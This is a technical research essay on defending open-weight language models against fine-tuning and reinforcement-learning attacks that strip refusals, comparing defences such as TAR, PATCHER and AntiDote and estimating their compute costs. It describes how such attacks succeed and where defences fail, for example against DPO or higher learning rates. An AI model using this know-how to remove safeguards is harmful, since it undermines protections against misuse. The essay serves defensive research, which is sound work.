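PATCHER's developers used TAR's official code and its recipe for refusals but changed several parts of the recipe. They set the weight on tamper resistance, λ_TR, to 4.0, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues used 0.1 for refusals and 4.0 for biosecurity. The higher value may have come from the example scripts for biosecurity and cybersecurity mentioned in the guide to TAR's code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. PATCHER's developers also reduced the simulated attackers' batches from 64 examples to 4.

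The starting model may matter more. TAR is meant to strengthen an existing safeguard, but the PATCHER experiments began with models that had none, and the paper's description of the TAR run doesn't mention adding one. With 250 updates and 4 examples per batch, TAR would have trained on about 1,000 pairs of refusals and harmful answers if it reused each batch throughout the simulated attack, as the original method does, while plain refusal training processed 60,000 examples. The TAR models may never have learned to refuse reliably, and testing them before the attack would show whether they had.

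The Llama3-8B result fits this explanation. PATCHER's developers ran out of memory training TAR on that model, so they tested a version released by TAR's developers. That version beat plain refusal training on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, but not on BeaverTails. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the released TAR model started from Meta's instruction-trained Llama.

TAR's developers could reasonably reject the Qwen comparison. The results are consistent with TAR being weak at preserving refusals, as the original paper and Hossain and colleagues found, but they are poor evidence that TAR does harm. Plain refusal training is a more reliable baseline than TAR for judging PATCHER.

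### Attacks that differ from the simulated one

PATCHER kept an advantage when the attacker changed the order of harmful and harmless data, but a higher learning rate raised the attack's average success rate to as much as 64%, compared with 80% for plain refusal training.

Some of PATCHER's apparent successes came from weak attacks. With the Muon optimiser, attack success was only 4.0% against PATCHER, but it was also only 7.1% against plain refusal training. *DETER* (2026), which studies tamper resistance built in during pretraining, notes that fine-tuning works less well when its optimiser differs from the one used in pretraining. Such a mismatch may explain the Muon result.

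PATCHER lost nearly all of its advantage when the attacker used a different loss function. The attack first used DPO, the preference method that TAR uses for refusals, to make supplied harmful answers more likely and the model's own refusals less likely. It then applied ordinary SFT. In one version of the attack, average success was 44.6% with PATCHER and 46.8% with plain refusal training. In the other, it was 42.1% with PATCHER and 40.7% with plain refusal training. PATCHER's developers conclude that DPO moves the weights in different directions from the simulated attack, and suggest simulating attacks with several losses.

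The DPO attack is the closest the experiments come to RL, which also lowers the probability of the model's own low-scoring answers. But DPO still relies on supplied harmful answers, so the result doesn't show how well PATCHER would resist RL. It does suggest that training against simulated SFT attacks prepares a model poorly for an attacker who also makes its refusals less likely.

### AntiDote: a network that generates the attack

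*AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, also avoids repeated fine-tuning. It trains a second network, called an adversarial hypernetwork, to produce harmful weight changes directly. The hypernetwork reads the defended model's internal activations on a harmful prompt and outputs a small low-rank change to the weights, in LoRA format.

Training alternates between the two networks. The hypernetwork first learns to generate changes that make the model prefer a harmful answer over a refusal. The defender then freezes the hypernetwork and trains the model to prefer the refusal even with the changes in place:

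L_safe(θ_D) = −E[ log σ( log π_adv(y_s | x) − log π_adv(y_h | x) ) ]

θ_D is the defender's own LoRA weights, π_adv is the model with the harmful change added, y_s is the refusal and y_h the harmful answer. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A separate loss preserves general ability, and the defender computes it without the harmful change.

Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, attacking them with SFT on data that was 20% harmful. On the largest, Gemma-3-27B, the harmful score after the attack was 9.8%, compared with 44.2% for ordinary supervised training, 33.0% for TAR and 13.5% for Booster. AntiDote had the lowest score on nine of the ten models.

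TAR beat ordinary supervised training on all ten, which is another reason to doubt PATCHER's comparison. Booster was also a strong defence here, but in the PATCHER experiments it barely differed from plain refusal training. The two studies used different models, data and judges, and such large reversals make it hard to rank the defences across papers.

Sanyal and colleagues argue that their method avoids the biased gradients of first-order approximations because its hypernetwork is fully differentiable. But an exact gradient through the hypernetwork is still only a substitute for the effect of real training, whereas PATCHER's vectors at least come from real training runs. The hypernetwork produces a change for one prompt in a single pass, while a fine-tuning attacker makes one lasting change that has to work for many prompts.

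### Using reinforcement learning to produce the attack vector

No published study appears to have trained or tested PATCHER with an RL attacker. None of the attacks in the PATCHER paper's appendices uses a reward. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which presents a later defence, also measures resistance with SFT and does not include PATCHER as a baseline. The case for RL-derived attack vectors is therefore an inference from how the method works.

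PATCHER's defence stage needs only the change in weights from a simulated attack. A defender could train a copy of the model using GRPO with a reward for harmful answers, subtract the original weights, and use the result as δ in the same defence loss. The defender would generate the rollouts once and then reuse δ for hundreds of updates.

RL-derived vectors would be worth the extra computation only if training with SFT-derived ones leaves the model vulnerable to some RL attacks. Research on ordinary training suggests that RL and SFT change a model's parameters differently. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared released models before and after each stage of training. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the parameters unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15%. Although sparse, the RL changes were full-rank, so AntiDote's low-rank changes could at best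 approximate them.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that SFT favours a model's principal weights, those most closely tied to its dominant internal directions, while RL with verifiable rewards mostly avoids them. Updating only the non-principal weights and those of small magnitude, together about 70% of the total, closely reproduced ordinary RL.

Neither study involved tampering, and Booster's partial success against RL suggests that protection might carry over between different weight changes. Still, the two studies and the DPO result are a reason to include RL-derived vectors in training.

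The propositions don't transfer directly to RL attackers, because they assume gradient descent on a fixed loss, such as the loss on a fixed dataset, and an RL attacker's training data changes with the model. This needn't matter in an idealised case, because the average reward is still a fixed function of the weights. But a real attacker estimates its gradient from a limited number of rollouts, and GRPO's rescaling and clipping keep its updates from following the exact gradient of the average reward.

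The bound on reuse also requires that a small change in the starting weights produce only a small change in the attack vector. Exploration can break this condition. If one rollout in 10,000 complies, an attack that draws 10,000 rollouts has about a 37% chance of finding no compliant answer. Two attacks on the same model could then produce very different vectors. The defender could run several attacks and keep the most harmful vector, but this would require more rollouts.

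A successful defence would make this problem worse. Once the model refuses almost everything, the simulated RL attack may find nothing useful to reinforce, and δ approaches zero. The defence loss then becomes

(1 − α) · L_safe(θ) + α · L_safe(θ + 0) = L_safe(θ)

which is plain refusal training. The defender might take the failed attack as proof of safety when a real attacker with more rollouts could still succeed. A short supervised stage before the simulated RL might restore the signal, as it did for Razin and colleagues, and the combination is worth simulating anyway because an attacker could use it too.

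The parallel version suits slow attacks, but its published algorithm would need a change. It computes δ by subtracting the defender's current weights from the attacked ones. Suppose an attack lowers a weight from 1.0 to 0.6 while the defender raises it to 1.2. The algorithm records −0.6, although the attack changed the weight by only −0.4, and the extra −0.2 undoes the defender's progress. The longer an RL attack takes, the larger this error can become. Subtracting the attack's starting weights instead would remove the error, but δ would still be out of date.

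L_safe measures only whether the model still refuses, not whether an attacker has used verifiable rewards to build an ability. To prevent the latter, the defender would need a different loss that keeps the attacked model bad at the task. On neutral tasks, this loss would also hinder legitimate users.

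## The gradients and cost of simulating a reinforcement-learning attacker

A defender could run TAR or PATCHER with weight changes produced by reinforcement learning. However, the defender's gradient would leave out how the starting weights affect which rollouts an RL attacker gets. The simulation would also take more computation.

No published defence appears to train against an RL attack on the model's weights. *HarmRLVR* (2025) noted that general-purpose defences against harmful RL were lacking. The closest work is *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which uses GRPO to train one language model to write attack prompts against another. The attacking model reads each reply before writing the next prompt, and earns a high reward when the defending model complies. But this attack changes only the defending model's input, not its weights.

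### How the starting weights affect an attack

Most of the relevant theory comes from meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which looks for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few RL steps. A defender instead wants starting weights from which a harmful task is hard to learn, but the gradients are derived in the same way.

Consider an attack that lasts one step. The attacker samples N rollouts from the released model and updates its weights:

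θ′ = θ + (η / N) · Σ A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i)

Here η is the learning rate and A_i is the advantage of rollout y_i. Let D(θ′) be the defender's loss on the attacked weights, such as PATCHER's refusal loss. Since the rollouts are random, the defender minimises the average loss over every batch Y that the attacker might draw:

F(θ) = Σ P_θ(Y) · D(θ′), summed over all possible batches Y

A change in θ alters the probability of each batch and also the attacked weights that the batch leads to. Applying the product rule gives

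∇F(θ) = E[ ∇D(θ′) ] + E[ η · H · ∇D(θ′) ] + E[ D(θ′) · Σ ∇ log π_θ(y_i) ]

where H = (1/N) · Σ A_i ∇² log π_θ(y_i).

The direct term, E[∇D(θ′)], accounts for the attacked weights moving with the released weights when the defender changes them. The update term, which contains H, accounts for the attacker taking a different step from a different starting point, even with the same rollouts. The remaining term, the sampling term, makes batches of rollouts less likely if they lead to a harmful model.

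*Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2021) proves this result for updates that use plain rewards, and writes the direct and update terms as a single term. GRPO's advantages don't change the structure, because they are constants once the attacker has drawn and graded the rollouts.

The first-order approximation keeps only the direct term, so the defender can always compute it from the attacked weights, even when the attacker uses RL. For an SFT attacker, the approximation drops only the update term, and PATCHER's error bounds cover the resulting error. The sampling term is zero for an SFT attacker because the attacker's dataset doesn't depend on the model, a difference from RL that *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) also points out. For an RL attacker, the approximation also drops the sampling term, and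 PATCHER's bounds don't limit the size of that term.

### A case where the sampling term dominates

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 0.1% of the time, and one adjustable weight controls this probability through a logistic function. The attacker draws 100 rollouts. If at least one complies, training adds 10 to the weight, which raises the compliance rate to 96%. Otherwise, the weight does not change. The probability that at least one rollout complies is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, so the average compliance rate after an attack is 9.2%.

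If the defender halves the initial compliance rate to 0.05%, the attack gets started only 4.9% of the time, and average compliance after an attack falls to 4.5%. Almost all of the benefit comes from attacks that never get started, since the final compliance rate in those that do drops only from 96% to 92%.

A first-order defender would count only the small drop from 96% to 92%. At the original weight, the direct term is about 0.005 and the sampling term about 0.086, so the first-order approximation gives roughly a twentieth of the true gradient. The update term is zero here because the attack always adds the same amount. The direct and sampling terms have the same sign in this example, but in a model with billions of weights, the changes that make compliance rarer could differ from those that make an attacked model refuse.

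The accuracy of the first-order approximation depends heavily on the attacker's budget. With 10,000 rollouts, at least one would almost certainly comply, and the sampling term would be about 1% of the direct term. The approximation is therefore reasonable when the attacker is sure to find something to reward. It is least accurate when success is uncertain, which is the situation a defence against exploration is meant to create.

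TokenBuncher and Reward Neutralization train the model to produce fewer rollouts that an attacker could reward, which serves the same goal without estimating the sampling term. A defender could add a similar objective to a first-order defence. Feng and colleagues partly tried this by combining TokenBuncher with SEAM, although SEAM doesn't simulate a full attack.

### How meta-reinforcement learning lost the same term

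Meta-RL researchers have already run into this problem with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. MAML runs a short inner loop of training on a task, then adjusts the starting weights so that the inner loop works better. *ProMP* (Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains that the theory was sound, but the original RL code accidentally dropped the sampling term, which accounts for the effect of the starting weights on the rollouts. *ES-MAML* (2019) lists several teams that noticed the error.

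*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2018) traces the error to how software computes RL gradients. The software differentiates a substitute loss that treats the sampled rewards as fixed numbers. The first derivative is correct, but a defender who differentiates through an RL attack also needs the second, and by then the substitute loss has lost part of the link between the weights and the samples.

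They illustrate this with a biased coin. Heads has probability θ and pays 1 − θ, while tails pays 1 + θ. The average payoff is 1 + θ − 2θ², so its second derivative is −4, but differentiating the substitute loss twice gives −2.

Their method, DiCE, restores the link by multiplying each reward by

exp(τ − stop(τ))

where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the random choices that led to the reward, and stop(τ) has the same value but counts as a constant in differentiation. The factor always equals 1, so it doesn't alter the loss. Its gradient, however, is the gradient of τ, and that supplies the missing part however many times the software differentiates.

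In one test by Rothfuss and colleagues, an agent on a flat surface had to reach one of the four corners without being told which, and it got a reward only when it came close to the right one. The agent trained with the original MAML code, which omits the effect on sampling, never learned to search and failed the task. An agent trained with their own estimator, which includes that effect, learned to visit each corner in turn and then go to the right one. A first-order defender's gradient also omits this effect, so it contains nothing that would train the model to make an attacker's search fail.

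The missing term matters less when exploration is easy. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) added a version of the term to MAML and called the result E-MAML. They tested both methods in Krazy World, a grid of tiles whose effects change from task to task, so the agent has to find out which tiles give rewards and which kill it. MAML eventually did about as well as E-MAML but took much longer. Rothfuss and colleagues found the two methods comparable on six simulated walking and running tasks.

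RL quickly removes refusals from an undefended model, so a first-order defender might make good progress at first. The missing term would matter more as the defence improved and compliant rollouts became rare.

### Noise in the full gradient

A defender could estimate the sampling term by running a simulated attack, measuring D(θ′), and multiplying it by the sum of ∇ log π_θ(y_i) over the rollouts. This estimate is correct on average, but Tang shows that its variance can grow in proportion to N, because each rollout adds another random gradient to the sum. An attack with 100 steps and 128 rollouts per step would add 12,800 of these gradients.

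Averaging over several independent attacks reduces the noise but takes more compute. If doubling the rollouts in each attack doubles the variance, the defender needs twice as many attacks for the same precision. Each attack also takes about twice as much compute, so the total roughly quadruples.

Tang proposes a biased estimate that is much less noisy. With u_i = ∇ log π_θ(y_i), it replaces the sampling term with

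(η / N) · Σ A_i · (∇D(θ′) · u_i) · u_i

The biased estimate credits each rollout only with the effect that its own part of the update had on the defender's loss, whereas the noisy, unbiased estimate credits every rollout with the whole loss. The biased estimate's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N and its bias in proportion to 1/√N. In Tang's small test problem, the unbiased estimate was more accurate with few samples and the biased one with many. The biased estimate also did consistently better on larger meta-RL tasks. Tang argues that most earlier methods presented as unbiased were unintentional variants of it.

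For a one-step attack, this correction would take fairly little compute. The dot product ∇D(θ′) · u_i measures how fast the log-probability of a rollout changes as the weights move in the direction ∇D(θ′). A defender could estimate it by nudging the weights in that direction and scoring the same rollouts again, without generating new ones.

The method would help least when successes are rare, though. If the reward is pass-or-fail and no rollout succeeds, every advantage is zero and so is the estimate. In the example with 100 rollouts, that would happen in about 90% of the simulated attacks. The method also assumes that the average over the rollouts is stable, which poorly describes an attack that depends on a single lucky answer.

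Other estimators make similar compromises. Rothfuss and colleagues' version ignores some interactions between actions within a rollout. In their tests, the standard deviation of DiCE's gradients was on average 60% higher than that of their version, and DiCE learned more slowly. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) lets the user choose how much bias to accept in return for less noise. ES-MAML avoids second derivatives by making random changes to the starting weights, running the inner loop from each, and moving towards the changes that worked best. In a defence, this would capture all the effects of the starting weights, but every random change would need its own simulated attack.

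The defender's own loss may need rollouts too. PATCHER measures refusal on a fixed dataset, but a loss that depends on whether the attacked model can complete a task requires running the model on that task. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) explains that these rollouts should come from the updated model, because reusing rollouts from before the update would require a correction that adds variance. The defender would therefore have to generate another set of rollouts after each simulated attack.

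### Exact gradients through a long attack

A real attack lasts many steps, and each step depends on the one before. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that makes it practical to compute exact gradients through long training runs. It works for models with billions of parameters and training runs of thousands of steps.

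The calculation must go through the training states in reverse order, from the final weights to the starting ones. Storing them all would take too much space. A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser's records, needs 112 GB for each state, or about 11 TB for a 100-step attack. REPLAY saves only some of the states and reruns parts of the training to recover the others. For T steps and a user-chosen k, it needs about 1 + log_k(T) training runs and stores on the order of k · log_k(T) states. With T = 100 and k = 10, that is three runs and roughly 20 states, or 2.2 TB.

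This would give a defender against SFT both the direct and the update terms. Engstrom and colleagues have also used such gradients to make training fail. They altered an image classifier's training data so that its accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the best previous attack had lowered it only to 91%. A defender would also be trying to make someone else's training fail, but would change the starting weights instead of the data.

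REPLAY needs training to be deterministic, so that a rerun reaches the same states. For RL, a defender could arrange this by saving the text of the rollouts, and the reruns would also take less compute than the original attack. But with fixed rollouts, the gradient no longer includes the sampling term. The defender would have to add it separately with a method like DiCE, which would make the gradient noisy again.

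The other limitation is that exact gradients aren't always useful. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often gave infinite or unhelpful gradients, because small changes to the set-up had erratic effects on the result. They solved this by redesigning the routine so that its results changed more smoothly. A defender can redesign the simulated attack in the same way, but the real attacker will use whatever routine works best. RL could make the problem worse, since a single compliant rollout can determine whether an attack gets started.

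### The cost of simulating an attack on refusals

Feng and colleagues report that their 100-step RL attack on Qwen 7B took 1.67 GPU-hours on H200s, compared with 1.50 GPU-hours for 500 steps of SFT. Each RL step therefore took about 5.6 times as much GPU time as an SFT step.

The next table estimates the cost of using this attack as an inner loop, both for TAR's 750 separate attacks and for the 15 that PATCHER reused. The estimates cover only the attacks and assume that they don't become more expensive as the defence improves. The last row also assumes that cost is proportional to the number of parameters.

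| Model | One attack (GPU-hours) | 750 attacks | 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 1.33 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.67 | 1,250 | 25 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.83 | 1,370 | 27 |
| Dense 405B model (estimated) | 97 | 72,000 | 1,450 |

Even without reuse, the defence is affordable for a small model. Simulating 750 RL attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $3,750, assuming a price of $3 per GPU-hour. That is about as much as instruction-tuning a model of similar size, or somewhat more. According to figures that Feng and colleagues collected, instruction-tuning took 500 H100 GPU-hours for Tulu 3-8B and 1,024 for InfinityInstruct-7B.

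For refusals, TAR used only 100 updates, which would reduce the compute to 167 GPU-hours. TAR also measures its loss at several points along each attack, and it could do the same with RL attacks. If each measurement takes as much compute as one SFT step, 25 of them would add less than 5% to the compute for an attack.

The time the attacks take could be a bigger problem than their cost. Each attack has to start from the weights left by the previous update, so the defender can't run all 750 at once. The attacks would take 26 days on two processors, the number Feng and colleagues used in their experiments. More processors would shorten this, though the time needed to generate long answers doesn't always fall in proportion.

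For the 405-billion-parameter model, 72,000 GPU-hours would cost about $216,000 at the same price. A company that can train such a model can afford that. This estimate is rough. The cost rose by only 26% from 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the true figure could be lower. It could also be higher, because a very large model has to be split across many processors that spend time exchanging data. Many of the largest open models also use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces computation but not the memory needed to hold the model.

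A 405-billion-parameter model needs about 6.5 TB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, or at least 46 H200s with 141 GB each, before counting rollouts and a reward model. The defender also has to keep its own optimiser state while the simulated attacker uses another optimiser. Tamirisa and colleagues handled this on an 8-billion-parameter model by moving the defender's optimiser state to CPU memory during each attack.

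Reuse reduces the attacks' compute so much that the rest of training uses more. Each of PATCHER's 15,000 defence updates computes two losses. If an update takes as much compute as two of Feng and colleagues' SFT steps, the updates would take 90 GPU-hours on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 25 for the 15 RL attacks. Reducing the attacks' compute further would then save little.

### The cost of simulating an attacker who trains an agent

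An attack that builds an ability can cost far more than one that removes refusals, because the model has to attempt long tasks, often with many tool calls, and someone has to build and run an environment for each attempt. The cost depends heavily on the task, so the figures in the first column below are assumptions. The dollar amounts again use $3 per GPU-hour.

| Assumed cost of one attack | 750 attacks | 15 attacks |
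|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 750,000 GPU-hours ($2.3 million) | 15,000 GPU-hours ($45,000) |
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 7.5 million GPU-hours ($23 million) | 150,000 GPU-hours ($450,000) |
| 100,000 GPU-hours | 75 million GPU-hours ($225 million) | 1.5 million GPU-hours ($4.5 million) |

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* warns that running a new attack for every update quickly becomes too expensive as attacks get longer, even with SFT. With agentic RL, a defender would reach that point much sooner. Reusing attacks across updates brings the costs in the first two rows of the table within a large developer's budget.

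Simulating the most serious attackers would still be too expensive. Suppose one attack cost $1 million, which is within the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed. The attacker would pay that once, but a defender would pay $15 million to simulate the attack 15 times and $750 million to simulate it 750 times. With $10 million for simulated attacks, a defender could spend about $670,000 each on 15 of them or about $13,000 each on 750.

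The simulated attack doesn't have to be as long as the real one if the protection carries over to longer attacks. TAR resisted many SFT attacks about eight times as long as those simulated during training, but no comparable figure exists for RL.

As a defence improves, simulating attacks on it also takes more compute, because later attacks need more rollouts to find a successful one. With a fixed budget per attack, a growing share of attacks would fail, and the defender might stop training too early.

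### Whether cheaper attacks would be good enough

The simplest way to save computation is to stop each simulated attack early. Running 20 steps instead of 100 would reduce the compute for 750 attacks on Qwen 7B from 1,250 GPU-hours to 250. But a short simulation can miss harm that appears later in the attack. In Cao's experiments, undefended Llama was still almost harmless after 20 steps of RL but not after 50.

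Longer simulations protected better against SFT in tests of both TAR and PATCHER, and Tamirisa and colleagues note that earlier work on self-destructing models found the same. A more promising way to shorten an RL attack is to skip its slow beginning. The defender could first fine-tune the copy on a few harmful answers, or add the previous attack vector to the new weights and continue from there. Either would produce some compliant rollouts early. But the defender would then no longer be training against an attacker who has to find the first compliant answer by exploration.

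Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory because the attacker's optimiser stores state only for the small added matrices. It doesn't save much compute on rollouts, since the whole model still has to generate every token. Feng and colleagues' LoRA attack was nearly as effective against refusals as full training, raising Qwen 7B's StrongREJECT harmful score to 77.6% compared with 78.6%, but it did less well on WMDP-evil.

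A defence trained on low-rank attacks may not resist full-parameter attacks, as Booster's failure against full-parameter SFT suggests. TAR had the opposite weakness, to low-rank attacks. A defender could train mostly on low-rank attacks and occasionally on a full-parameter one, but nobody seems to have tested how many full-parameter attacks are needed.

A developer can't use attack vectors from a smaller model on a larger one, because a vector from a 3-billion-parameter model has the wrong dimensions to add to a 405-billion-parameter model. Smaller models could still help the developer choose the reward, attack length and loss weights. Trying 40 combinations of settings with 750 attacks each would take about 40,000 GPU-hours on Qwen 3B, compared with 2.9 million on the 405-billion-parameter model. But good settings may not carry over to the larger model, since TAR's effect varied even between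 models of the same size in Hossain and colleagues' tests. A small model may also fail at every dangerous task that a large one could learn, so it would be poorly suited to simulating an attacker who trains an agent.

Although RL was found to leave 68.5% to 96% of parameters unchanged, every simulated rollout still runs through the whole model, and the defender doesn't know in advance which weights will change. Updating only the weights that *The Path Not Taken* identified would save some of the optimiser's memory but none of the compute used to generate answers.

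Sparse changes make attack vectors easier to store. At two bytes per value, a full vector for a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 GB. If only 4% to 31.5% of the values are nonzero, they take 32 to 255 GB, plus a record of their positions. A defender could then keep many vectors from different rewards and prompts, and train against all of them in rotation. This variety would make reusing vectors more effective, since training against only one kind of attack leaves the model less protected against others.

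If RL moved the weights in a nearly straight line, a defender could imitate a long attack by running a short one and multiplying the resulting weight change by five or ten. The defender could then measure how harmful the enlarged change makes the model. The change wouldn't have to match a real attack exactly, as long as it was harmful in a similar direction. This would fail if the short attack had produced no compliant answers, because the weight change would be useless at any scale. Nearly straight movement in ordinary RL would therefore be weak evidence about attacks on a defended model, where progress may depend on a rare success.

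### What is affordable and what would work

A defender can feasibly simulate RL attacks on refusals, even for the largest open models, but it is unclear how much protection this would provide. The approximation that makes it feasible leaves out the defender's influence on the attacker's exploration. Estimating that influence by averaging 100 attacks per update would take about 125,000 GPU-hours on Qwen 7B and more than 7 million on a dense 405-billion-parameter model. It would probably be better to suppress rewarded rollouts with a separate objective and use simulated RL to defend against attacks that start learning anyway.

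Using more compute to simulate attackers who train an agent could make a defence stronger, but the defence would still hinder ordinary users who train on the same tasks.

Running PATCHER with 15 RL attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 115 GPU-hours by the estimates above, or about $350, so cost doesn't explain why RL-derived attack vectors remain untested on refusals. A second run with SFT attacks would show whether the RL vectors add any protection. Both models should then be tested against RL attackers with increasing numbers of rollouts, since the first-order approximation is least reliable when the attacker can barely find a compliant answer.
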